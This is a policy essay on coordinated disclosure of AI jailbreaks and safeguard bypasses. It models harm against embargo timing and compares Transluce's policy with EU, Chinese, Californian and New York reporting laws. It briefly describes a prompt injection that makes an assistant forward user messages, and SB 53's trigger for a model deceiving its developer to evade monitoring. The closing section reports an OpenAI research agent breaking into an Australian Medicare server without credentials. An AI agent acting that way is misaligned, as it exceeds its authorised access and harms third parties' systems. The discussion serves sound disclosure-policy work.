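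A published jailbreak may be more dangerous than a published software flaw, because the prompt itself is the exploit and anyone can copy it and use it the same day. An attacker who reads a description of a software flaw usually has to write a program to exploit it. When someone else publishes that program, attacks can follow quickly. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* describes honeypots that detected attacks on a flaw in Fortinet's FortiNAC, a network security product, within six days of the release of exploit code.

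### A simple calculation

The following calculation shows how these effects interact. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements. A provider learns of a flaw on day 0 and fixes it on day *F*, and the finder publishes it on day *T*. The flaw does *a* units of harm a day while it is secret and *b* units a day once it is public but not fixed. Total harm is then:

Harm = *a* × min(*F*, *T*) + *b* × max(*F* − *T*, 0)

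Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 5, and the provider would take 180 days without a deadline.

| Case | Fix | Publication | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | Day 180 | After the fix | 180 |
| Provider meets a 90-day deadline | Day 90 | Day 90 | 90 |
| Provider is 30 days late | Day 120 | Day 90 | 90 + 5 × 30 = 240 |
| Provider ignores the deadline | Day 180 | Day 90 | 90 + 5 × 90 = 540 |

The deadline reduces harm only if the fix arrives before day 108, because 90 + 5 × 18 is 180. More generally, if the provider would have fixed the flaw on day *F₀* without a deadline, the fix must arrive before day *T* + (*a*/*b*) × (*F₀* − *T*). That cutoff is day 135 if *b* is 2 and day 99 if *b* is 10.

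A government setting a deadline can't know in advance which providers will meet it. If every provider either fixes the flaw on day 90 or ignores the deadline completely, the deadline reduces average harm only if more than 80% of them meet it. The benefit comes mostly from providers that hurry to avoid publication. Publishing after a missed deadline usually makes that case worse, but if finders never published, providers would have less reason to hurry next time.

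The software studies give a very rough idea of *b*. In the honeypot data, secret flaws drew an average of 0.55 attacks per computer per day. Adding 0.11 or 0.74 attacks makes *b* about 1.2 or 2.3 times *a*. If publication also made a patch 2.37 times as likely on any given day, as the 137% estimate might suggest, it would cut the average remaining wait by the same factor, and so reduce harm as long as *b* was less than 2.37 times *a*. Publishing may therefore have been worthwhile for software at that time, clearly at the lower value of *b* and slightly at the higher. But attacks on honeypots are not the same as harm, and a published jailbreak prompt could easily have a much higher *b*.

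### How the timing changes for AI flaws

A provider can often change a filter within hours, so a 90-day deadline is much too long for this kind of repair. The provider could leave users exposed for almost three months and still comply. But a quick filter change may block only the reported wording. A framework could therefore set a deadline of a few days for a first mitigation and a longer one for a repair that also stops variants.

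Some flaws need months of retraining, which a deadline can't shorten much. If the provider needs 180 days even with a deadline, publishing the full method on day 90 triples the total harm in the example, from 180 to 540. The deadline reduces total harm only if it gets the fix out before day 108. If a general description is published instead, and it raises daily harm only to 1.5, that cutoff moves to day 150.

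Suppose the three providers in the bypass example fix their models on days 10, 60 and 150. If attackers can switch to whichever model still has the flaw, the relevant fix date is day 150. Publishing on day 90 then gives harm of 390, compared with 150 for waiting. Publishing on day 10, when the fastest provider may want to announce its fix, would be even worse. A common publication date protects the slower companies' users but lets the slowest company delay everyone. The coordinator should therefore set a final date at the start and move it only if the slow provider shows real progress.

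**Open weights.** Nobody can recall downloaded copies, so *F* never arrives for some people. In this example, publishing a working method on day 90 would cause 3,290 units of harm over two years, compared with 730 if it stayed secret. Publishing the method can't speed up a complete fix, because none is possible, so there is little reason to do it. A general warning can still help companies that run the model, because they can add their own filters.

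**Flaws without an attacker.** When a flaw has no attacker, an embargo mainly protects the provider's reputation. If a chatbot invents drug doses, for example, publication gives criminals almost nothing and lets users know to check the answers. Daily harm might fall by half when people learn of the problem, so *b* would be 0.5. With a fix on day 180, total harm is 90 if the finder publishes immediately, 135 if she waits 90 days, and 180 if she waits for the fix.

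### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that the finder controls when the flaw becomes public, but someone else may find it too. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and that another company, Wiz, independently found both. If two defenders can find the same flaw with their tools, attackers with similar tools may find it as well. Secrecy then becomes less valuable each day, which favours shorter embargoes.

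Daily harm also changes over time. Arora and colleagues found that attacks jumped after publication and then declined, so treating *b* as constant probably overstates the harm from publishing early. But the formula leaves out harm after the fix comes out, when some customers won't have installed it.

There is also an older argument against disclosing software flaws at all. Eric Rescorla, cited by Arora and colleagues, argued in 2004 that finding flaws doesn't improve software enough to outweigh the drawbacks of disclosing them. Google's doubts about jailbreak bounties are similar. But Rescorla's argument is about the value of each repair, so it doesn't justify hiding how often safeguards fail.

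### The rules people use now

Ninety days is a common deadline for publishing software flaws, but some are longer or shorter. The Zero Day Initiative, which reports software flaws to vendors, gave OpenAI 120 days, from 24 February to 24 June 2026, for a flaw it had reported, according to vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-29475* (2026). CERT/CC published the 2025 jailbreaks only 50 days after telling the first companies.

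#### Transluce's two categories

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* may contain the most useful existing rules for AI. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, adopted the policy on 27 August 2026. It was designed to meet an AI Evaluator Forum standard that requires evaluators to publish and follow such a policy.

Transluce divides flaws into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability must be reproducible, clearly undesirable, and likely to give malicious people meaningful help in the near term, and have a specific technical fix that the developer can feasibly make. The category includes ordinary leaks and break-ins, as well as a small minority of safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce normally tells the developer first and delays publication by no more than 60 days, though it can agree to wait longer if the developer is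 making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It may also tell other companies whose systems might share the flaw.

For behavioural flaws, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, manipulation and harm to users' mental health, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. For example, it may publish sooner if the information would help consumers choose a safer product without meaningfully helping attackers.

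This division largely separates flaws that become more dangerous after publication from those that become less dangerous. But a flaw must have a feasible fix to count as a security vulnerability, so the 60-day rule may not cover a dangerous jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix. An exception for hazardous information lets Transluce withhold the details of such a jailbreak, especially for open-weight models. A government would do better to classify a flaw by what attackers could do with it and consider separately how long a fix should take.

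Another exception lets Transluce skip advance notice for developers that have no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives companies a reason to treat researchers well. But if Transluce published a working attack without notice, the company's users would suffer much of the harm, so a government rule should still require notice for dangerous flaws.

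Transluce also accepts that a non-disclosure agreement may prevent it from following the policy when a company gives it special access. In these cases, it promises only to follow the policy's spirit as far as the agreement allows.

#### Secrecy without an end date

Some companies' terms let the company decide whether findings are published. Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which covers security vulnerabilities in the AI company's systems and services, protects researchers only if they keep their findings confidential until they and the company have agreed on disclosure. Unless a term like this sets a final date, a company can prevent publication by not agreeing. The non-disclosure agreements for biological jailbreak bounties have no end date either.

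In the calculation, permanent silence works well if the provider fixes the flaw quickly anyway, but it removes one reason to do so. It also may not keep the flaw secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X because they don't want to sign agreements to stay silent. They also cite Anthropic's warning that, without legitimate and well-paid ways to report, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Under older software norms, the embargo lasted a few months, and researchers could warn other affected companies during it.

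#### When to change the date

OpenAI has proposed a process for handling critical flaws in widely used software, based on its two-month response to the PHP flaws. It has not set the length of the embargo and has asked maintainers, researchers and operators for advice. Zorz reports that the people handling a flaw would reconsider the embargo's end date if attackers started exploiting the flaw, someone leaked it, a public patch revealed it, or slow repairs increased the risk to users.

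A framework for AI flaws could use the same triggers and let the coordinator decide whether to change the publication date. If a working prompt has already leaked, secrecy mainly keeps users uninformed, so the coordinator should warn them immediately. Slow repairs are harder because publishing the flaw might force the provider to act or might only help attackers. It is usually better to start with a warning that leaves out the attack method.

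### What to publish and what to withhold

A finder doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Each kind of information can have its own date.

| Information | When to publish it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reports, their severity, and time to fix | On a regular schedule, such as every three months | Very small totals may point to a particular flaw |
| That a flaw exists, which products it affects, and what users can do | After the fix or at the deadline, but sooner if attackers already use it | Attackers learn which product to try |
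| The general type of method | After every affected provider has fixed it, or at the final date if the danger is limited | Skilled attackers may work out the rest |
| Working prompts and harmful outputs | Not publicly if they give dangerous help | Anyone can copy them |

Even a short notice carries some risk. OpenAI wrote in its plan that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", as Zorz reports. A notice that a chatbot can be jailbroken reveals little, since people already expect that, but a notice that it fails on one unusual type of input gives attackers a place to start. The coordinator should therefore check the wording with the affected providers, but no provider should be able to veto it.

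Withholding prompts also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a finding is real. The coordinator can let a few qualified researchers try to reproduce the result and publish whether they succeeded. For flaws that don't help attackers, such as invented court cases, the finder can publish the prompts and outputs so that anyone can check the finding.

The finder may also want to withhold some prompts from the provider. Transluce says it may do this with attack prompts so that it can later verify a fix. If, for example, the provider blocks the 20 prompts it received but the model still fails on 20 similar ones, the flaw has not been fixed. The finder or coordinator can run the withheld prompts before agreeing that the flaw is fixed.

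Published statistics should be defined so that providers cannot improve their figures without improving their models. The time to fix should run from the day the provider received the report to the day the model passed a test with new prompts, not the day the provider changed a filter. Providers should also publish how many flaws remain open after the deadline, since the average time to fix leaves out flaws that were never fixed. Comparing companies by the number of reports would be misleading, because a company with a better reporting channel will usually receive more.

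Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that public data of this kind could be used to set mandatory repair times. Until that data exists, a government could start with a waiting period of 60 or 90 days before misuse flaws are published to the general public, then shorten or extend it for each type of repair as data becomes available.

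## Software laws that require reports before harm occurs

A government may want to hear of a flaw long before the waiting period for telling the public ends. The European Union and China already require early reports of flaws in ordinary software. Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell software in the EU have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in it. Since 2021, companies that supply software in China have had to report any flaw within two days of learning of it, even if no attacker has used it. Both laws can apply to AI products, but neither clearly covers jailbreaks.

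### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Under Article 14, a manufacturer that becomes aware of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send three reports:

- **Early warning, within 24 hours.** This lists the EU countries where the manufacturer knows the product is available.
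- **Notification, within 72 hours of becoming aware.** This describes in general terms the product, the flaw and how attackers exploit it. It also covers what the manufacturer has done, what users can do, and how sensitive the information is.
- **Final report, within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.** This covers the flaw's severity and impact, the fix, and anything known about the attackers.

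The deadline for the final report is counted from when a fix is available, so a manufacturer that never produces a fix never has to submit that report. This matters for AI because some flaws in a released model may have no complete fix. The authorities can ask for an interim report in the meantime.

Manufacturers must also report severe incidents, and the first two deadlines are the same. An incident can be severe before it does any damage, for example if an attacker gets malicious code into the channel that delivers a product's updates.

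The manufacturer files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its product security decisions. That team forwards it to its counterparts wherever the product is available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and the CSIRT can tell them if the manufacturer is slow.

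A company that reports late or not at all risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect*. Small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) explains that the reporting duty covers products sold before it took effect and continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them. Companies don't have to search their old products for flaws, but they must report any exploitation they learn about.

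Good-faith research doesn't trigger the duty to report. If the researcher who found the bypass affecting three providers tells one of them about it, that company doesn't have to notify the authorities under Article 14 until it has reliable evidence that someone malicious has used the flaw. The "early warning" therefore comes after at least one attack has succeeded.

### The first weeks of operation

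The reporting platform opened on the day the duty began. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), the first version works only in English and only through a web form, so companies can't connect their own systems to it. A company that chooses the wrong national team may have to file again. The Act also allows anyone to voluntarily report any vulnerability or near miss, and the platform will accept these reports in a later phase.

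ENISA does not appear to have published how many reports it has received or whether any concerned AI. Its first technical report on trends is not due until September 2028. Until then, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the 24-hour deadline helps defenders or mostly produces rushed reports.

### Which AI products the Act covers

The Act covers a product together with its "remote data processing". This means processing on distant servers that is designed by the manufacturer or under its responsibility, and that the product needs in order to perform one of its functions. Whether the Act covers a hosted model therefore depends largely on how people use the model.

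| AI product | Does the Act apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Connected toy or home assistant with a chatbot | Yes | It is a connected hardware product |
| Provider's own phone or desktop app | Yes, probably including the model behind it | The app doesn't work without the provider's servers |
| Another company's app that calls the model | To the app, but probably not the model | The app's maker did not design the model and is not responsible for it |
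| Model available only through a website or programming interface | Probably not | It is a standalone online service |
| Downloadable model that the provider makes money from | Probably, at least to the software that comes with it | The Act defines software as "computer code", and weights are numbers |
| Free, open-source model that the provider doesn't make money from | Generally no | The Act covers only commercial supply |

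Mondaq also concludes that standalone cloud services generally fall outside the Act. In July 2026 the Commission published guidance with 67 examples and use cases, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* (2026). The law firm Noerr says the guidance addresses software as a service and remote data processing, among other subjects. The guidance is not binding, so a court could still interpret the Act's scope differently.

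Phone apps narrow the gap for online-only models. A company that offers the same model on a website and in an app would have to report an exploited flaw in the app, which would also alert the authorities to the flaw on the website. The gap matters most for companies that sell access to a model only through a programming interface. Their customers' apps may fall under the Act, but the customers often can't see an attack on the model itself.

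### Whether a safeguard bypass is a vulnerability

A prompt injection that makes an assistant app forward the user's messages exploits a vulnerability in the ordinary sense of the word. If the app's maker has reliable evidence of such an attack, it should report the attack within 24 hours.

Jailbreaks are harder to classify. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and it takes its definition of "cyber threat" from the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act. That definition includes anything that could harm computer systems, their users or "other persons". Read literally, a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to help build a weapon could be a vulnerability, because the weapon could injure other people.

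The reporting duty is narrower because it requires evidence that a malicious actor exploited the flaw "in a system without permission of the system owner". In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, the European Union describes this as a security breach and gives weak login checks as an example. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison hasn't suffered a breach in that sense. Oddly, whether a jailbreak meets the permission condition also depends on who owns the system. A person who jailbreaks a hosted chatbot is using the provider's computers against its terms, but a person who jailbreaks a downloaded model at home owns the system and doesn't need anyone else's permission.

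The narrow reading is also more practical, because manufacturers must report any actively exploited vulnerability, regardless of severity. If jailbreaks counted, a provider with millions of users might have to file a new report every time someone used a new wording to get a mildly harmful answer. Article 14 therefore probably does not require a report of the three-provider bypass, even after someone has used it. A government that wants reports of jailbreaks should ask for them explicitly and set a severity threshold, instead of relying on a definition written for software.

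### The disclosure policy duty from December 2027

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers must have and enforce a coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy, provide a contact address for reports, and fix vulnerabilities "without delay". Once an update is available, they must publish information about the flaw, though they can wait until users have had a chance to install the update if publishing sooner would be too risky.

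This requirement covers flaws that nobody has exploited, which the current reporting duty leaves out. Many AI vendors have no reporting channel, and that would become a breach of the law. The Act doesn't set a deadline for acknowledging reports, give reporters a safe harbour, or require a policy to accept reports of jailbreaks, but it requires a contact point that isn't limited to automated tools. SpaceXAI's email address might meet that requirement, even though Barton-Cooper got only an automated response from it.

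The recitals recommend a process that lets the manufacturer repair a flaw before anyone gives details to "third parties or to the public". This is ordinary practice for a flaw in one company's product, but when a flaw is transferable, the third parties include the other affected providers. A company could therefore cite this recommendation to justify a policy that stops the finder from warning them. Guidance on AI products could prevent this by treating coordinators and other affected providers as part of the disclosure process.

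Under the Act's one duty to pass on flaws, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component and share any fix it has written. If a toy company found a flaw in a model it had built into its toys, it would probably have to tell the model's developer. The developer would not have to tell a competitor whose separate model failed in the same way.

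### What the NIS2 Directive adds

Online services fall mainly under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's 2022 law on the security of important services and infrastructure. The Cyber Resilience Act's recitals place software as a service under NIS2, except for most small companies. A hosted chatbot from a large provider is therefore probably covered, although it must still meet the directive's definition of a cloud service.

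NIS2 has similar deadlines but a different trigger. A covered company has 24 hours to give an early warning of a significant incident, 72 hours to send a fuller notification, and a month after that to send a final report. An incident can be significant if it could cause severe disruption or considerable damage, even if it hasn't yet, but it must be an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. A flaw that no one has exploited is therefore not an incident, and a jailbreak that only produces dangerous text probably isn't one either. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* specifies when incidents at cloud providers and some other digital services count as significant.

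NIS2's rules on coordination are more useful to people who find AI flaws. Each EU country must designate a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) to coordinate between finders and companies. This team contacts the companies, helps the finder, negotiates the publication date and manages flaws that affect several organisations. Finders can ask to stay anonymous. NIS2 defines vulnerabilities as flaws in either products or services, so this help extends to models available only online.

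The researcher whose bypass affects three providers could therefore report it to a CSIRT in the EU, as she could to CERT/CC in the United States. The team might have no one who can test a model, or might consider jailbreaks outside its remit. The EU could pay for the expertise and instruct existing CSIRTs to accept these reports, without creating a new coordinator for AI flaws.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying the authorities doesn't in itself increase a company's liability. This protection has no expiry date, whereas the US law on sharing cyber threat information does.

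### China's rules on known flaws

China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. A company that supplies hardware or software must report a vulnerability in its product to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The report covers the product's name, model and version, and the flaw's technical characteristics, danger and reach. The company must also immediately notify the supplier of any faulty component.

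The rules also restrict publication. Finders may not publish a flaw before the supplier has made a fix available, unless they first assess with the supplier whether early publication is needed and report to the authorities. They may not publish tools made to exploit the flaw. During major national events, they need permission from the Ministry of Public Security to publish any flaw. They may not give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals, except the supplier of the affected product.

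The last restriction would be a serious obstacle to disclosing an AI flaw that transfers between models. If a Chinese researcher found that a bypass worked on DeepSeek's model and two American ones, the rules would seem to let her tell all three companies but not CERT/CC. The rules also leave unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. Like EU law, they treat online services differently from products. A company that finds a flaw in a network it operates must verify and repair the flaw, but the two-day reporting duty falls on product suppliers.

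Log4Shell shows how such a duty can affect those who find flaws. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered the flaw in November 2021 and, following normal coordinated disclosure practice, told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. Chinese media reported that the ministry then suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told it promptly. Alibaba Cloud hadn't made the software, so the case suggests that Chinese companies may feel pressure to report more than the written duty requires.

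### Flaw, exploitation or harm

These laws differ mainly in which event starts the reporting period. The following example applies each trigger to an AI flaw, assuming the law covers it. A provider receives a report of a serious bypass on day 0 and needs several months to fix it. Attackers start using the bypass on day 40, and the provider finds this in its logs on day 50. On day 75, the provider learns that someone has been harmed.

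| What triggers the duty | Deadline | Government hears by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known flaw, as in China | 2 days | Day 2 | Produces the most reports, mostly about flaws that have no fix yet |
| Exploitation, as in the Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours | Day 51 | Depends on the company noticing the attack |
| Harm | 24 hours, for comparison | Day 76 | Comes too late for the first victims |

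Requiring a report once a flaw is known gives officials the most time to act, but without a severity threshold, the reports would overwhelm them. Participants at the DEF CON trial wrote 200 flaw reports on one model in two days.

Requiring reports only once a flaw has been exploited filters out most of these reports, and it works fairly well when attacks leave clear traces. SAFECode, a software industry group, lists signs of exploitation that include confirmed break-ins, records of successful attacks, and evidence from a breach investigation. A jailbreak leaves only a conversation in the provider's logs, which may look like one with a curious user or a safety tester. The requirement also gives companies a reason not to monitor their models, because those that don't will rarely become aware of exploitation. Evidence from outsiders reduces this problem, since according to SAFECode, the Commission's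 guidance recognizes that a company can become aware through customers, researchers or governments.

A rule that requires reports once harm has occurred is the easiest to justify to companies, since everyone agrees that an injury matters. But when someone gets around a model's safeguards to get help with a weapon, the harm may come long after the conversation and in another country, and the provider may never learn that its model was involved.

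For AI flaws, a combination would probably work better than any one of these. A provider could be required to report a flaw only if it had confirmed the flaw and rated it above a set severity threshold. Evidence of exploitation would shorten the deadline to 24 hours and lower the threshold, because the danger is no longer hypothetical. In the example, officials would hear about the flaw within days of the provider's confirmation instead of on day 51, but they wouldn't receive hundreds of reports about minor flaws.

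### Stockpiles of unfixed flaws

The strongest objection to early reports is that they give governments a collection of unfixed flaws, which spies or anyone who broke into the collection could exploit. Dozens of security specialists raised this in an open letter to the EU in October 2023, while the Cyber Resilience Act was still a draft. They asked the EU to ban the use of the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attacks, and to require reports only after a fix was available. They also wanted good-faith research exempted from the reporting requirement.

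China's experience gives the worry some support. In 2022 Microsoft wrote that Chinese state hackers had used more previously unknown flaws over the past year, and that this probably reflected the first full year of the new reporting rules. Microsoft inferred this link from timing, and the hackers may instead have become better at finding flaws themselves.

EU legislators accepted only part of the specialists' advice. They excluded good-faith research, but kept the 24-hour deadline and put no ban on intelligence use into the reporting articles. The Act relies on several other limits:

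- **Less detail.** The 72-hour notification describes only the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, so a company doesn't have to hand over working attack code.
- **Restricted access.** When a flaw has no fix or workaround, the authorities may share information about it only with those who need to know.
- **Delayed sharing.** The first CSIRT can hold a report back in exceptional cases. In a draft of the detailed rules, the European Commission gave three grounds: the nature of the information, doubts about whether a CSIRT due to receive it next can keep it confidential, and a compromised or unavailable platform. The final version is now law, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026).
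- **Partial notice to ENISA.** In the most sensitive cases, ENISA initially learns only that a report exists, which product it concerns and the general nature of the exploit.

Because the EU's duty covers only flaws that at least one attacker already has, a spy agency gains less from the authorities' list than it would from a list of flaws known only to the manufacturer. The severity-based duty suggested above would weaken this protection somewhat, since officials would learn of dangerous bypasses that nobody had used.

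AI providers can make up for that by reporting less detail. An official deciding whether to warn hospitals or other companies needs to know what the bypass enables, which models it affects and when a fix is likely, but rarely needs the prompt itself. A law could therefore exclude working prompts from the report and let only the coordinator's testers request them. An intelligence agency could still learn from the report which kind of weakness to look for. That is a reason to also ban offensive use, even though outsiders can't easily check compliance.

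## Laws that require AI providers to report incidents

Legislators wrote the software laws for other products, so they don't suit AI models well. The European Union, California and New York now have laws specifically for developers of the most capable models, and each law requires them to report certain incidents to a government office. The EU's requirement covers the most incidents. The two state laws cover so few that they probably wouldn't have required a report of either of two prominent cases in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers.

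None of the three laws makes a provider file an incident report about a dangerous flaw that nobody has used.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same developers, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
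| Trigger | A serious incident | A critical safety incident | The same definition as California |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
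| What becomes public | The Code doesn't require publication of incident reports | Yearly anonymised totals, starting in 2027 | Yearly anonymised totals, starting in 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Flaw that has harmed no one | No incident report, but the provider may have to update its risk report | Only if the model deceives its developer | Same as California |

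### The EU's serious incidents

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most advanced models on the EU market. Providers must report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises these models. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that this duty is separate from the one for "high-risk" AI systems. The Act counts an incident as serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

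Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but doesn't give a number of days. The voluntary Code of Practice does. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory sends its initial report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights;
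- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

Providers have longer to report a death than a cyberattack, presumably because an attack may still be spreading and it takes longer to establish that a chatbot contributed to someone's death. Each reporting period starts when the provider learns of its model's involvement or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

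The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, what the provider has done, and what it recommends the authorities do. If the provider doesn't know something yet, it records the gap and files anyway. It sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

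The final report must include a root cause analysis with the inputs that produced the harmful output and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. If a jailbreak caused the incident, the AI Office could therefore receive the working prompt. By then the provider has probably repaired its model, but a competitor's model may still fail on the same prompt. The Code doesn't require the AI Office to warn that competitor.

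The Code and the Act also differ on cybersecurity breaches. The Code sets a separate deadline for reporting them, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't list them, and under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail. A breach that shuts down a hospital qualifies under both, but if an intruder only reads some files, a provider could argue that no serious incident has occurred.

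The Act sets the fines, so providers that haven't signed the Code face them too. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, lists the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, with enforcement from 2 August 2026. A provider that hasn't signed can more easily dispute what "undue delay" means.

#### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Providers don't have to file an incident report for a near miss, but if a serious incident follows, their report should mention any connected pattern of near misses.

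The AI Office can also learn about near misses through Model Reports, though more slowly. Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the Office a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. One of the Code's examples is a near miss involving the signatory's own model or a similar one from another company. The signatory must send the update to the Office within five business days after managers approve it.

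The AI Office could learn of the three-provider bypass in this way before anyone used it. The listed reasons for a provider to reassess its whole safety framework include safeguards becoming much less effective, and a bypass serious enough to undermine the case for releasing the model would require a new Model Report. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to a duty to report flaws. But the provider decides whether the bypass is that serious, and it need only finish the update in "a reasonable amount of time".

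### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
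- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

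Most of these definitions require severe harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, for example, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft until someone was hurt. Under the EU's Code, it would have five days to report it. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers uses a slightly wider definition that includes property damage, but that chapter protects employees who speak up and doesn't change what the company must report.

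If someone used a jailbreak to get instructions for a poison and killed one person, a provider that has signed the Code would have ten days to report the death. Under California's SB 53, the provider would probably have no duty to report it, because one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. It would have to report only if a jailbreak counted as losing control of the model. SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, and a jailbroken model is usually doing what its user asked.

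Deception by the model is the only reporting trigger that doesn't require harm. It covers one important kind of near miss, in which a model hides its behaviour from the people monitoring it. Ordinary jailbreaks don't qualify, because the user deceives the model.

A developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". This rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a provider's staff discover that a user has bypassed the safeguards and seems to be planning an attack, the rule doesn't require them to alert anyone, although other laws might.

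#### What New York changed

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment that largely rewrote it, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, introduced as the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same four kinds of incident as California's law. The amended Act also has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

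The main difference is the ordinary deadline. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident. New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. New York's wording should make it harder for a company to delay reporting by putting off a formal conclusion.

The financial services department can also write rules, and the Act specifically lets its new office consider additional reporting requirements. The office could perhaps use this power to require reports of near misses or serious flaws without new legislation, though developers might challenge a rule that went far beyond the incidents in the Act. In both states anyone can report a critical safety incident, so an outside researcher doesn't have to rely on the company to do it. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether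 to review the public's.

The states' penalties are small for the companies they cover. A provider with $30 billion in yearly revenue could in principle be fined up to $900 million in the EU, compared with $1 million in California for failing to report one incident. The states' penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Smaller developers of equally powerful models must also report incidents, but these provisions set no fine if they fail to.

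### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual public safeguards, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on emails and text messages the government released on 23 November, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

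OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

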